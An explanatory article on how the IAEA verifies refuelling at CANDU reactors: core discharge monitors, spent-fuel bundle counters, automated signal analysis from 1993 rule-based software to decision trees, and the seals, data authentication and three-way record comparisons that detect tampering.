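The team had received no firm estimates of the radiation levels in advance, and they say they were lucky that the detectors' sensitivity suited those levels so well. In the vault, the beryllium detector's background was about 1,300 counts per second, so a ten-second reading would contain about 13,000 counts. Random variation in such a reading is about the square root of that number, or 114 counts, which is less than 1%.

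The peaks from pushes were far larger than this, three to nine times as high as the continuum, the slowly changing signal on which they sat. Random noise therefore did not make pushes hard to detect. It was harder to work out what had caused each rise in the signal.

### One refuelling run as the detector recorded it

In the run that Halbig and Monticone describe in most detail, the operator refuelled three channels in eight pushes, discharging sixteen bundles. The times in this table start when the trolley brought the beryllium detector into the vault.

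| Time | Activity | Beryllium detector's signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Trolley enters the vault | Background of about 1,300 counts per second |
| Before 4,000 s | Machines remove the plugs from the first channel | No visible change |
| Just before 4,000 s | First push, from a channel 15 m away | Sharp peak |
| Nine minutes later | Second push from the same channel | Larger peak |
| Until about 8,000 s | Machine replaces the plugs and moves to the next channel | Rises and dips, with a gradual decay whenever the machine stands still |
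| Just after 8,000 s | Two pushes from a channel 11 m away | Two more peaks |
| Later in the run | Four pushes from a third channel | Four peaks, each with a small hump on its leading edge |
| About 19,000 s | Machine comes down onto the trolley | Very large rise, with a pause halfway up |
| Afterwards | Trolley travels to the central service area | Gradual decay |
| End of the run | Machine pushes the fuel into the storage port | Small bumps, then zero |

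The nine minutes between the first two pushes gave the system time for about 50 readings. That is ample for separating them.

The detector did not register the removal of the first channel's plugs because the machine contained no spent fuel yet. Once it held spent fuel, every turn of its magazine (the rotating drum that holds the bundles) moved a strong source of radiation and changed the signal. The second push from the first channel gave a larger peak than the first because its bundles had been closer to the centre of the core, where they absorbed more neutrons. The last four peaks had humps because the machine pulled each pair of bundles slightly and then pushed it back to make sure it was secure. An analyst who did not know this might count an extra push.

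The largest signal in the run came when the fuelling machine was brought close to the detectors, not during a push. At about 19,000 seconds the reading rose sharply and stayed high, in a block the researchers called a monolith. They needed the station's fuel handlers to explain it. The carriage that moves the machine across the reactor face had brought it down to the trolley's elevator, and the reading levelled off halfway up its rise during the handover between the two. The elevator then lowered the machine to the trolley bed, only 1 to 3 m from the detectors. A program that counted every large rise as a push would have wrongly recorded a discharge.

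Smaller monoliths then appeared in the signal at the storage port as the magazine turned. The first push into storage showed up as a small dome on top of one monolith, and the second as a bump in the middle of another. The remaining pushes fell between monoliths. The signal dropped to zero after the last push, which suggests that the 1,300 counts per second in the vault came from the reactor and its systems rather than from contamination on the detectors or trolley.

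The researchers could plot the data within two to four hours of collecting a disk. They then asked the fuel handlers about anything puzzling and planned what to check in the next run. This is a sensible way to learn what refuelling looks like, but in routine use inspectors rely on the monitor to check the operator's records, so they have to be able to recognise normal patterns without the operator's explanation.

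The bare ionization chamber registered both the pushes and the machine's movements. The shielded chamber registered the movements but no push peaks, so it could corroborate the other detectors' readings but could not replace them for counting pushes.

Halbig and Monticone conclude that the method was clearly usable for monitoring discharges. They do not compare the total number of pushes the detectors registered in five weeks with the number in the station's log, so the trial is good evidence that a push produces a recognisable signal but does not give a rate of missed or false counts.

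### Evidence that the signal came from fuel

While the fuelling machine stands still, the signal falls only because the radioactive material inside the machine decays. The rate of the fall indicates the kind of material. When several materials decay together, an analyst fits the slow decay at the end of the record, subtracts it from the earlier readings, and repeats this with what remains.

Halbig and Monticone identified three half-lives this way: 74.8 minutes, 15.9 minutes and 51.8 seconds. Shorter ones were certainly present, but readings 10 to 11 seconds apart could not resolve them. Caesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years and cobalt-60 about five, so neither would have faded noticeably during a run. The detectors were therefore measuring freshly irradiated fuel, not old contamination moving past them.

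The half-lives also help explain why the detectors could follow the fuel for at least five to seven hours after the first push. In five hours, the part of the signal with the 74.8-minute half-life falls by a factor of only about 16, while the part with the 15.9-minute half-life falls by a factor of nearly 500,000.

The researchers could not establish where all the neutrons came from, because their fission chambers counted both neutrons that gamma rays freed inside the detector and neutrons from elsewhere in the vault. After talking to IAEA staff who knew CANDU reactors, they had assumed that a push released very few neutrons into the vault, but they had reason to doubt this by the time they wrote the paper.

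Neutrons could plausibly come from at least two sources outside the detector. One is the fuel itself, because some fission products emit neutrons directly for a short time after discharge. The longest-lived important one, bromine-87, has a half-life of about 55 seconds, close to the 51.8 seconds measured in the trial. The match is suggestive, but many gamma emitters also have half-lives of around a minute. The other possible source is the heavy water around the fuel in the channel and fuelling machine, where gamma rays can free neutrons as they do in the detector.

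Direct emission cannot explain the whole signal. In the nine minutes between the first two pushes, bromine-87's output would fall by a factor of more than 800. Any neutron counts that decayed with the two longer half-lives must have come from neutrons freed by gamma rays, wherever that happened.

Halbig and Monticone point out that the signal definitely came from discharged fuel in either case. That is enough for counting pushes. Which case applies matters more to someone designing the detector, because an energy threshold for gamma rays does not exclude neutrons from outside.

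### Fixed stations at Darlington

By 1990 a permanent system was being installed at Unit 2 of Darlington, another multi-reactor station in Ontario. Its detectors stayed beside the reactor instead of travelling with the fuelling machine as earlier ones had, so they could record the reactor's radiation continuously, regardless of how the trolleys moved.

*Application of Neural Network and Pattern Recognition Software to the Automated Analysis* (Howell, Eccleston and colleagues, 1993) describes the layout of such a system but does not name the station. *Automated Software Analysis of Nuclear Core Discharge Data* (Larson, Halbig and colleagues) shows start-up data from the same kind of system, labelled "Reactor 2" and dated November 1990. The label and dates fit Darlington Unit 2.

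The system had four measuring stations, two on each face of the reactor. Each consisted of a GRAND and an enclosure with four detectors:

- two fission chambers surrounded by heavy water, for neutrons
- one bare ionization chamber
- one shielded ionization chamber

The enclosure was also covered in cadmium, which absorbs slow neutrons and so would have kept out some of the stray neutrons that made the results at Bruce A harder to interpret. Fast neutrons could still get through and slow down in the heavy water. Larson and colleagues therefore describe a detector that responds to photoneutrons from its own heavy water as the ideal case.

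Both faces needed detectors because neighbouring channels discharge in opposite directions, so a single set would have missed much of the refuelling. At Bruce A, the trolley's detectors had registered many, but not all, of the pushes on the far side of the reactor, and those signals were only slightly above background. Howell and colleagues found that a discharge on one face had no significant effect on the detectors at the other.

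Each face had two stations, so both detected a push there, and the one nearer the channel recorded the larger peak. The difference between the peaks roughly indicates where on the face the fuel came out, and Howell and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate that location. The designers also wired one fission chamber in each enclosure to another station's electronics in case a GRAND failed.

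Each GRAND produced five channels of data because one of its fission chambers supplied two of them. Larson and colleagues report that a channel recorded up to 7,855 readings a day, or one every 11 seconds. The 20 channels at one reactor could therefore record up to about 157,000 readings a day.

The fission chambers gave more stable results than the ionization chambers. A fission chamber counts neutrons for the whole interval between readings, so even a brief burst adds to its total. The system sampled the current from the ionization chambers for only part of the interval, so the height recorded for a push depended on when the sample was taken. Howell and colleagues therefore used the neutron data for their analysis, though longer samples could have made the ionization chamber readings less erratic.

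The power station that Bot and Messner leave unnamed is very likely Darlington. Darlington has four reactors. With four stations at each reactor and four detectors at each station, a full installation would have 64 detectors, the same number as the system whose complexity led to the VIFM. Sixteen GRANDs would also account for nearly all of that system's 17 additional pieces of computerised equipment.

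### The VIFM core discharge monitor

The VIFM version still measures neutrons and gamma rays, but shared electronics replaced the separate GRANDs. Its gamma-ray detectors are presumably silicon diodes, as in the bundle counter, instead of ionization chambers. At Bruce A, the electronics had needed more than a tonne of lead shielding because they had to be near the detectors. Bot and Messner later made it possible to put fission chambers in inaccessible areas while keeping their amplifiers within easy reach of technicians.

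The monitor also tracks the reactor's power. When no fuel is outside the core, the background rises in proportion to power, so analysts can compare it with a baseline recorded at full power:

power as a percentage of full power = current background ÷ background at full power × 100

If the background at full power were 1,300 counts per second, a reading of 650 would mean the reactor was running at half power. Howell and colleagues report that one channel of the earlier GRAND system measured reactor power to within 5%, and recommend averaging all the channels to improve the accuracy and reveal a faulty channel. In Larson and colleagues' start-up data, power rises from about 10% to 100% in one afternoon, with intermediate levels at about 21%, 33% and 51%.

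A power record helps inspectors because plutonium production depends on how long a reactor runs and at what power. They can compare the record with the operator's account, including any claim that the reactor was shut down. The background is also a continuous check on the equipment. If it disappears while the reactor is known to be running, there is a problem with the detector, its cable or the electronics.

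Whitlock and Trask proposed extending the comparison by using the reactor's own measurements of neutron intensity across the core to predict refuelling operations. Software would compare the predictions with the fuelling machine's movements and the core discharge monitor's record, and inspectors would look only at significant discrepancies. Most of the extra data would come from the operator's instruments, so the IAEA would first need a way to make sure nobody had altered it.

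Fuel can also leave the core while the reactor is shut down. The IAEA's equipment handbook describes neutrons as the normal signal for a discharge at power, but the agency's review software can confirm discharges in both conditions. The gamma-ray detectors matter more during a shutdown because the neutron signal fades. After a day without power, even the part of that signal that had a half-life of 74.8 minutes at Bruce A would have fallen by a factor of about 600,000. The fuel would still emit intense gamma radiation from longer-lived fission products, but most of it would have too little energy to release neutrons from heavy water.

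Different refuelling methods produce different signals. Alessandrello and colleagues report that some CANDU stations use a fuel separator method, and that the IAEA's traditional analysis cannot easily turn the resulting core discharge signals into bundle counts. The difficulty lies in interpreting the signals, so good detectors alone do not solve it.

Some evidence of refuelling is detectable even outside the reactor's containment. *Neutron Detection Monitoring Outside Of Containment Of A Power Reactor* (van der Ende, Cellucci and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier measurements there that showed signs of spent fuel moving during refuelling at power. The team then measured neutrons outside Darlington Unit 2 for nine months after its refurbishment, to follow changes in the core's fissile material as the new fuel settled into a normal operating pattern. Detectors there would be much easier to install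 and repair than detectors in the vault. However, the shielding reduces the neutron signal to near background, and detecting signs of fuel movement does not yet amount to counting pushes.

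## How does a radiation record become a bundle count?

A core discharge monitor records radiation levels and when it measured them. A person or program then has to decide which rises in radiation came from fuel. Howell and colleagues describe how, in the early 1990s, a safeguards inspector plotted a day's readings, counted the large spikes and compared the total with the operator's declaration. Each large spike represented one push of two bundles, so eight spikes meant that the operator should have declared sixteen bundles.

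The inspector also had to recognise and exclude the smaller spikes and decay curves from spent fuel inside the fuelling machine, so the count depended on how the inspector judged the shapes in the radiation record.

### Hundreds of pushes in millions of readings

The 20 channels at one reactor produced about 14 million readings in 90 days, or around 100 megabytes of data. According to Howell and colleagues, a typical on-load reactor discharged 55 to 65 bundles a week, or about 350 to 420 pushes in 90 days. Each push raised the signal only briefly. To check every channel for every day, an inspector would have had to look at 1,800 graphs for a single reactor.

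The electronics dealt with part of this by discarding readings that did not differ significantly from their neighbours, which left 10 to 20 megabytes. Larson and colleagues describe an even stricter filter, which passed about 2% of the readings to the collection computer. Each stored reading had a timestamp, so the gaps did not confuse later analysis. But the filter was already a first step of interpretation, since nobody could recover the readings it discarded.

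### The Los Alamos program of 1993

Howell, Larson and their colleagues wrote a prototype program, CDM Analysis, to find the pushes automatically. It works in two passes:

1. The program slides an average along the record and flags any reading where the signal jumps more than 10% above or below that average.
2. It returns to the flagged readings, groups those that are close together in time, and marks the highest reading in each group as the middle of an event.

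The 10% threshold produces a list of places that an inspector might want to examine. The user raises the threshold to 50% to find only fuel pushes.

The average has to slide because the background changes with the reactor's power and as the spent fuel in the machine decays. If the threshold were fixed before refuelling began, the radiation reading could stay above it long after a push was over.

In the following made-up series, the detector takes a reading every ten seconds, and its signal has been steady at 1,000 counts per second. The average covers the latest four readings that stayed within the 10% limit. Consecutive flagged readings count as one event.

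| Time | Reading (counts per second) | Sliding average | Difference | Over 10%? | Over 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% | no | no |
| 10 s | 1,180 | 1,000 | +18% | **yes** | no |
| 20 s | 1,020 | 1,000 | +2% | no | no |
| 30 s | 1,000 | 1,005 | 0% | no | no |
| 40 s | 2,400 | 1,005 | +139% | **yes** | **yes** |
| 50 s | 4,000 | 1,005 | +298% | **yes** | **yes** |
| 60 s | 1,700 | 1,005 | +69% | **yes** | **yes** |
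| 70 s | 1,300 | 1,005 | +29% | **yes** | no |
| 80 s | 1,080 | 1,005 | +7% | no | no |

At 10%, the program flags five readings and groups them into two events, one at 10 seconds and one centred on 50 seconds. At 50%, only the second event remains, and the count is one push, or two bundles. The small rise at 10 seconds could have been the magazine turning.

A push should easily exceed the 50% threshold, since even the smallest push peaks at Bruce A were about 200% above the underlying signal. False counts are the bigger concern, because a loaded fuelling machine moving towards the detector, as at Bruce A, would also exceed the threshold.

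Power changes can exceed the threshold too. In Larson and colleagues' start-up data, the reactor went from 33% to 51% of full power in about 20 minutes, which raised the background by more than half. Unlike the signal from a push, this signal does not come back down. CDM Analysis marks the beginning of a power change where the average background starts to climb or fall steeply, and the end where it levels off. It displays power changes and fuel discharges in different colours.

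Howell and colleagues write that the 50% threshold finds all the fuelling spikes in a set of data. They do not count missed and false pushes against the station's log, so it is hard to know how far to trust the claim. They had only about 30 days of data, all from a reactor starting up. Larson and colleagues were more cautious. The program could flag a stretch of the record but could not identify what had happened there, and they wanted inspectors to treat it as an aid and still examine all the data. They also hoped that someone would replace the sliding average with a more accurate technique.

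### Clocks that disagree

A push on one face of the reactor produces peaks in up to ten channels. A program has to recognise these peaks as one event, or it may count the same push twice. Comparing the channels also shows whether one of them has stopped working properly or someone has tampered with it.

Larson and colleagues found that the clocks in the GRANDs, the electronics packages at the four stations, were not synchronised. The same push could be recorded at different times on different GRANDs, which made it harder to match peaks by time.

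This was not much of a problem for two stations on the same face. Both had a clear peak, and the program took the highest one near the expected time. It was harder to find the corresponding moment in the record of a GRAND on the opposite face, because the push left little or no trace in that station's detectors.

The backup wiring solved this problem because it connected one neutron detector in each enclosure to the GRAND across the reactor. The northeast enclosure, for example, had one detector connected to the northeast GRAND and another to the northwest GRAND. A push on the east face produced a peak in both GRANDs' records, so each GRAND timestamped the same event.

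If the northeast GRAND recorded the peak at 14:03:20 and the northwest GRAND recorded it at 14:05:00, the northwest clock is 100 seconds ahead. The program can then subtract 100 seconds from the northwest GRAND's other timestamps. Larson and colleagues call this a pseudo-synchronisation. It is accurate to about ten seconds, the interval between readings, which is enough when pushes are several minutes apart.

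An inspector who compares the radiation record with the operator's declaration can mismatch pushes if the station's clock and the monitor's clock disagree. For example, if the clocks differ by ten minutes and two pushes were nine minutes apart, the inspector could easily match the first push in one record with the second in the other.

### Where did the fuel come from, and how long had it been in the core?

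A count does not show whether the operator refuelled the declared channels. Larson and colleagues first tried to work out the channel from the heights of the peaks at the two stations on the same face. By the inverse-square law,

height at nearer station ÷ height at farther station = (distance to farther station ÷ distance to nearer station)²

The strength of the fuel's radiation cancels out in the ratio of the two peaks. If one peak is four times as high as the other, the fuel emerged twice as far from the station with the lower peak. Many points on the reactor face satisfy that condition, so the ratio alone cannot identify a channel. The measured peaks also scattered too widely around the formula for it to give exact locations.

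The team then used neural networks, programs that learn a relationship from examples, to identify a region of the reactor face instead of a single channel. The first network took the peak heights from the ten channels on one face as inputs. It had two hidden layers of nine nodes each and three yes/no outputs, enough to label eight regions. A second network divided the face into four quadrants.

A third network estimated burnup, the energy each kilogram of fuel has produced. Inspectors care about burnup because fuel removed early contains plutonium better suited to weapons. Each spike comes from two bundles at once, so the network could estimate only the pair's combined burnup, which it sorted into four categories.

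The 30 days of data contained about 170 discharges, from 90 of the reactor's 460 channels. Howell and colleagues considered this minimal for training and testing. They report that the eight-region network, trained on 63 events, was right for 82% of 72 test events, and that the burnup network was right 92% of the time.

Larson and colleagues' longer report makes these results look weaker. There, the test set is all 88 events on the reactor's east face, including the ones that the network had trained on, and 72 is the number of correct answers. Since 72 out of 88 is 82%, Howell and colleagues appear to have given the number of correct answers as the size of the test set. The results for events that the networks had not trained on are a better guide to how they would perform at a working reactor:

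| Network | Events used for training | Correct out of all 88 | Correct out of unseen events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region, eight choices | 63 | 72 (82%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |
| Region, four choices | 32 | 68 (77%) | about two-thirds of 56 |
| Burnup, four choices | 48 | 81 (92%) | 33 of 40 (82%) |

Guessing among eight equally common regions would be right one time in eight, so the network's 36% accuracy shows that it had learned something. But it is still wrong about most new events, so an inspector could hardly use its answers to challenge an operator's declaration.

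The burnup network did much better, but it had an easier task than it would have in normal operation. All the fuel discharged during start-up had come from the last four positions in its channel, and its burnup happened to fall into four distinct groups. Larson and colleagues acknowledge that this explains part of the result. In normal operation, bundles spend time at different positions along a channel, which affects how much radiation they emit. Both papers predict accuracy close to 100% given data from all 460 channels and a complete cycle of fuel through all 13 positions in each, but neither had results from such data.

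These percentages measure how well the networks classified pushes that the program had already found, not how accurately bundles were counted. A network could score 100% even if the program had missed one push in ten. Putting pushes in the wrong region would lower the network's score, but the bundle total could still be right.

### Merging the two counts

For years, the IAEA counted bundles with in-house software that searched the core discharge monitor's signal for the signature of a discharge. According to Alessandrello and colleagues, the agency has since updated this with the Integrated Review and Analysis Package (IRAP), which combines the results from the core with those from the bundle counter at the spent fuel bay.

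The second record helps with the kind of ambiguity that CDM Analysis could not resolve. If the core record contains nine large rises and the counter at the bay then registers sixteen bundles, one of the rises was probably a machine movement. But two bundles may instead have gone somewhere else, so someone has to examine the discrepancy rather than let software drop the ninth event.

The IAEA's development plan, *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*, describes IRAP as adequate for investigating events in "non-complex measurement systems". The IAEA planned to finish configuring IRAP for every facility that sends data to headquarters remotely, and to put it on inspectors' laptops for use in the field. Another system, CASCADE, was to store operators' declarations and link them to the instrument data for the same inspection, so that inspectors could compare the two in one place.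 Alessandrello managed this work.

By then, 148 facilities in 33 countries were sending data to Vienna, and the IAEA was receiving about a terabyte a month, twice as much as three years earlier. At the 1993 rate of 100 megabytes per reactor every 90 days, about 30,000 reactors would produce that much. Radiation counts are therefore a tiny part of the total, and the IAEA attributes the pressure on its network mainly to larger files from cameras and other devices. It considers it harder to develop software that can combine very different kinds of data quickly enough for inspectors, who may need an answer within 48 hours, than to transmit the data.

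At a few complex sites, operators wait for that answer. In 2020 the agency built its first Near Real Time System, for a spent fuel store at Chornobyl. The software compares instrument data with the operator's declaration and can signal the operator to proceed or hold, for example before someone welds a loaded cask shut. A false alarm would stop work at the plant, rather than just take up some of an inspector's time as it does in a quarterly review.

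### Reactors that use a fuel separator

Merging the two records did not work well at the CANDU stations that use the fuel separator method, because the core count was unreliable. A separator is a device on the fuelling machine that divides the bundles entering the machine from the column of fuel behind them. Alessandrello and colleagues describe the problem as difficulty in deconvolving the signal, or separating its overlapping contributions, so the peaks from successive bundles probably overlap.

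A simple threshold can miscount bundles when their signals overlap. If a second pair in the made-up series above had come out at 70 seconds, before the signal from the first had died away, the readings would have stayed over 50% throughout. The program would have grouped them into one event with one maximum and counted two bundles instead of four. Lowering the threshold would not help, because the readings between the two peaks would still be above it.

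The IAEA tried three kinds of machine learning on the problem. A recurrent neural network processes readings in order and retains information from earlier ones, so it seems well suited to a signal that changes over time. A decision tree classifies an event through a series of tests, each depending on the result of the last. A random forest combines the results of many such trees. The agency's staff prepared the data by extracting features from the raw neutron and gamma-ray counts.

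To give an invented example, the first question in a decision tree for this job might be whether the neutron peak is more than three times the level before it. If it is, the next question might be whether the signal dipped and rose again within a minute, and a yes would classify the event as two pairs. The 50% rule of 1993 is in effect a tree with one question and a threshold that a person chose. A trained tree has more questions, and training sets its thresholds using examples in which the right answer is known.

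The recurrent network gave good results, but it needed a lot of computing power and was harder to build into IRAP. The trees and forests did as well or better. Their results were also easier to interpret, and programmers could rewrite the models in any language. The IAEA made the decision tree IRAP's main method for reactors with separators, but left open the option of replacing it later.

Being able to interpret the result matters a good deal in safeguards, because if the count differs from the declaration, the inspector has to explain the difference to the operator. With a decision tree, the inspector can point to the question that led to the difference. Such an explanation is much harder to get from a recurrent network.

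The source of the right answers in the training examples also matters, but Alessandrello and colleagues don't give it in their abstract. The counter at the bay would be an independent source. If the answers came from operators' declarations instead, a false declaration could train the tree to accept a signal it should flag.

They put the improvement at "an efficiency greater than 20% if compared to traditional algorithms". This is the only figure in the abstract, and they do not define it there. In detector work, efficiency usually means the share of real events that a system registers. If it means that here, the older method did badly at these stations. No method can find more than 100% of the bundles, so the older one found at most 83% of them if the new one found 20% more, or at most 80% if the gain was 20 percentage points. Efficiency could also refer to the time that a review takes,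 in which case the figure has no bearing on accuracy. Under any of these readings, the figure only compares the two methods and does not show how many bundles the decision tree misses or counts falsely.

### Automated review since 2021

The IAEA's more recent published work on automated review at CANDU plants concerns camera images. In *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System*, Thomas, Pollack and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to recognise casks of spent fuel being moved from the pool to dry storage. They chose these transfers because reviewing the footage is especially burdensome for inspectors. In tests, the networks were far more accurate at finding the activities inspectors care about than the usual software, which flags anything that moves, though the abstract includes no error rates.

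The networks run automatically on images that arrive at headquarters and flag events in the inspectors' review software. The software can also fill in a draft report with a list of activities. The inspector then decides what each event means. Larson and colleagues wanted a similar role for their program thirty years earlier.

*Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models*, a paper by researchers from the European Commission, the IAEA and a Spanish university, lists the main obstacles to moving such a system to another plant: no ready-made models exist for the relevant objects, the objects and activities differ greatly between facilities, and labelling training images is slow. Methods for reading radiation records would probably take work to move too, since the separator stations already needed their own.

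The IAEA's *Emerging Technologies Workshop Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, on the agency's 2025 workshop, describes benefits of AI for analyzing data and reviewing surveillance footage. The agency has since made AI one of its strategic initiatives, called SGAi. Yet the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), which lists the capabilities for which the agency needs outside support, still includes highly automated processing and review of instrument data through a single interface. The development plan for 2022 and 2023 included the same item in almost the same words. That plan also listed more effective verification of spent fuel from on-load reactors, which is missing from the 2026 list. The agency may now be satisfied with its methods for these reactors, or it may no longer need outside help to improve them.

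## How is the count protected against tampering and bypass?

Correct analysis of the radiation record is useful only if the fuel passed the detectors and nobody changed the data. The IAEA cannot assume either, because the operator controls the building and the IAEA's instruments run for months without an inspector present. In 1979, Allen and Stirling already expected bundle counters to be tamper-indicating, meaning that interference leaves evidence even if the equipment cannot withstand it.

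### Watching the other exits

A bundle counter covers only one port. According to the IAEA's 2011 equipment handbook, the agency uses seals and surveillance to monitor every diversion path it considers credible at a facility's boundary, so that material moves only through the declared measurement points. Besides the yes/no monitors at Point Lepreau's fresh fuel and ancillary ports and the cameras on its doors and airlocks, Hadfield and colleagues mention monitors at the cooling-water outflows of the spent fuel bay, so the agency apparently treated those outflows as possible exits too.

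Detecting whether any irradiated fuel has passed is easier than counting bundles. No irradiated fuel should ever pass a yes/no monitor, so any detection needs an explanation, whether one bundle went by or two. An empty record is harder to interpret. Three months without a detection may mean that no fuel passed or that the detector stopped working. A core discharge monitor measures the reactor's background radiation, which shows that it is working, but a monitor at a side port may receive very little radiation for years.

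The original yes/no monitors at Point Lepreau were thermoluminescent dosimeters, small crystals that store energy from radiation and release it as light when heated. They need no power supply or cable, but they record only a total dose, so inspectors could learn that fuel had passed but not when. The IAEA serviced them once a quarter, so an event could be almost three months old when inspectors learned of it, which is about as long as the agency has to detect diverted plutonium in spent fuel. By 2000 the IAEA was replacing the dosimeters with electronic detectors that record the time, duration and energy signature of each event. Inspectors can use the time to check what the cameras and the operator's log recorded at that moment.

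The cameras improved too. Inspectors used to visit every month to change the film in half a dozen cameras, which they had to carry in and out of controlled radiation areas. A permanently cabled video system then let them visit less often. According to the handbook, cameras are most effective in storage areas, where few activities look like the removal of nuclear material. Airlocks are harder to monitor because people and equipment pass through them during normal work.

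The IAEA has to know where a plant's exits are to cover them all. The operator describes the plant in a standard questionnaire, which the agency uses to work out how someone might remove fuel and where to put its instruments. Inspectors can then visit to check the description. The agency also has a laser scanner that can confirm, to within millimetres, that a room's structure has not changed since an earlier scan. It uses the scanner particularly for hot cells, the shielded rooms where operators handle highly radioactive material remotely.

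### Detectors that back each other up

In the core discharge monitor that Howell and colleagues describe, one neutron detector in each enclosure is wired to a GRAND on the opposite face of the reactor. The designers intended this wiring as a backup in case a GRAND failed, but Larson and colleagues used it to align the clocks.

The east face has ten channels of data, five from each of its two enclosures. This table shows how many would still work after various failures:

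| Failure | East-face channels still working | Without cross-wiring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Northeast GRAND fails | 6 | 5 |
| Both east GRANDs fail | 2 | 0 |
| All detectors in the northeast enclosure fail | 5 | 5 |

The cross-wiring matters most in the third case. If one GRAND were out of action, the other station on that face could still register pushes. If both were out, only the two cross-wired neutron detectors would still monitor the face, because they report through the GRANDs on the west face.

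Two of the five channels come from the same fission chamber, and Howell and colleagues say the second channel can be used to detect tampering. An unexpected difference between the two suggests a problem in the wiring or electronics rather than the fuel.

Spare detectors of the same type can share a weakness. Where nuclear material is difficult to access, the IAEA often covers a credible diversion path with two independent devices, such as a seal and a camera, so that no single fault or act of tampering could defeat both. The core discharge monitor and the bundle counter come close to this standard. They are in different places, and the core discharge monitor relies mainly on neutrons while the bundle counter uses gamma rays.

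Some invented error rates show how much independence is worth. A CANDU 6 discharges about 2,900 pairs of bundles a year at full power. Suppose that each instrument misses 1% of them, or 29 pairs. If the misses are unrelated, the number of pairs that both instruments miss is

2,900 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.3 per year

or about one pair every three and a half years. Now suppose that both instruments depend on one computer, which is out of action 1% of the time. They would then miss the same 29 pairs every year, and a comparison of their records would not reveal it.

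The two instruments in the VIFM can share a computer, which saves money but allows one fault to stop both records. Such a fault would at least leave a visible gap that inspectors could investigate.

### Protecting the record

Besides the tamper-indicating cabinet and its backup power supply, the IAEA uses seals. It puts them on enclosures that contain nuclear material and on those that protect its instruments' signals. Each seal has a unique identity, so nobody can simply replace a broken one with another of the same kind. Inspectors send some seals to headquarters to be examined and check others on the spot. In 2009 the agency verified about 19,700 seals removed from equipment and containers, and another 8,500 in place.

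Data need their own protection once they leave the sealed cabinet. According to the handbook, data are trustworthy if they come from the intended source, have not changed on the way and belong to a particular time. Cryptographic authentication can establish all of this. The instrument uses a secret key to compute a code from each reading, then sends both. The IAEA's software checks that the two match. Anyone who changed the reading would need the key to produce a matching code. The message also includes a time or a running number, so that nobody can pass off an old reading as new.

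This protects a reading only once the instrument has computed the code. If that happens in the cabinet, the signal is unprotected along what can be a long cable from the detector. Computing the code at the detector would solve this. Bot and Messner report that this had long been desirable for the VIFM but had not been possible, because it required electronics that could withstand a great deal of radiation.

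Radiation gradually damages a chip by leaving trapped electric charge in the thin insulating layers of its transistors. To get a sense of the scale, suppose that the electronics beside a bundle counter receive one gray per second for five seconds as each pair passes. (The gray is the unit of dose to a material, and for gamma rays it is about equal to the sievert.) This is only a few percent of the dose rate that Aydogdu and Tsang calculated almost in contact with newly discharged fuel. With four pairs a day through one port, the yearly dose would be

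1 gray per second × 5 seconds × 4 pairs × 365 days = 7,300 grays

Many ordinary commercial chips fail after a few hundred grays, so at this rate they would last only weeks. A silicon diode that only has to register gamma rays is much simpler than a circuit that must compute codes correctly for years. Bot and Messner solved the problem with a highly miniaturised circuit built from separate components instead of a single chip.

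The IAEA has to assume that operators may know how the equipment works. Canadian organisations designed much of it, and in its *Advance Contract Award Notice* (2015), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission announced that it intended to hire a Canadian company to train IAEA inspectors on the VIFM. Authentication suits this situation because its security depends on keeping the key secret, not the design.

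The agency keeps some information from operators. It generally does not share detailed instrument data with states, because someone who knew exactly what an instrument had measured might be able to exploit its errors. This concern applies mostly to instruments that weigh or assay material, but a record of which bundles a counter had missed would be sensitive for the same reason.

Instruments also produce state-of-health data, such as battery level, temperature, storage space and signs of tampering. These data help with the problem of the empty record, because a detector that reports no fuel and normal health is more convincing than one that reports nothing. For systems that transmit remotely, technical staff review the health data daily, with a delay of up to three working days. The health data also need authentication, since a false report of good health could hide a failure. The agency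 may also keep a fault confidential until it is repaired.

Commands sent to the instruments need the same protection, because the IAEA can remotely set an instrument's clock or change how often it takes readings. The equipment has to verify that such a command comes from the agency.

The agency wants operator declarations to carry a time and a digital signature, so that their order is clear and the operator cannot later deny having sent them. It recommends the safeguards mailbox, an email system that lets a state send signed and encrypted declarations and get confirmation of receipt almost immediately. Because the time is on record, the operator cannot quietly revise a declaration after learning what the instruments counted.

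### Comparing the core, the bay and the operator's records

At Point Lepreau in 2000, inspectors came every three months to compare the bundle counter's records with the station's fuel loading records. They also checked the station's records against the reports Canada's regulator had prepared from them for the IAEA. The station did not yet have core discharge monitors, which Hadfield and colleagues describe as the ideal, and its vault cameras had failed early. The IAEA therefore had no independent count of the fuel leaving the core.

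With both instruments in place, inspectors have three figures to compare. In this invented example, they would expect sixteen bundles in each column, and one figure differs by a pair:

| Core count | Bay count | Declared | Possible innocent cause | What inspectors need to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **18** | 16 | 16 | The software mistook a machine movement for a push | An undeclared pair left the core and did not reach the pool |
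| **14** | 16 | 16 | Two pushes overlapped, or the monitor missed one | Someone interfered with the core monitor, or the extra pair at the bay came from somewhere else |
| 16 | **14** | 16 | The counter missed a pair, or a pair was still in the fuelling machine | A declared pair disappeared between the core and the pool |
| 16 | **18** | 16 | A pair discharged in the previous period arrived late | Irradiated fuel entered the pool from an undeclared source |
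| 16 | 16 | **14** | The operator made a clerical error or a late entry | The operator discharged fuel that it meant to keep off the books |
| 16 | 16 | **18** | The operator entered a push twice | A pair left by a route that neither instrument covers |

When the figures disagree, inspectors cannot simply accept the one that appears most often. In the third row, two of the three figures are sixteen, but the other is what inspectors would see if someone had taken a declared pair on its way to the pool. They have to check the time of each event, the camera images and whether the instruments were working properly. If the counter's battery failed during the transfer, a missed count becomes more likely. If all the instruments were working, inspectors may have to count the fuel in the pool.

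The comparison period also matters, because fuel can stay in a fuelling machine for hours, as it did at Bruce A. A comparison that ends at midnight can therefore show a shortage that disappears by morning. Bundles also sometimes return from the storage bay, according to *Safeguards experience in the timely and unequivocable detection if irradiated fuel transfer*, a paper about the IAEA's bundle counters. A counter that detects direction can subtract these returns, but inspectors still need to match each one with an entry in the operator's records.

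Totals can also agree by accident. If the core monitor misses one push and mistakes a machine movement for a push on the same day, its total is still sixteen. Matching each push with an arrival at the bay reveals both errors, because one arrival has no push before it and one apparent push has no arrival after it.

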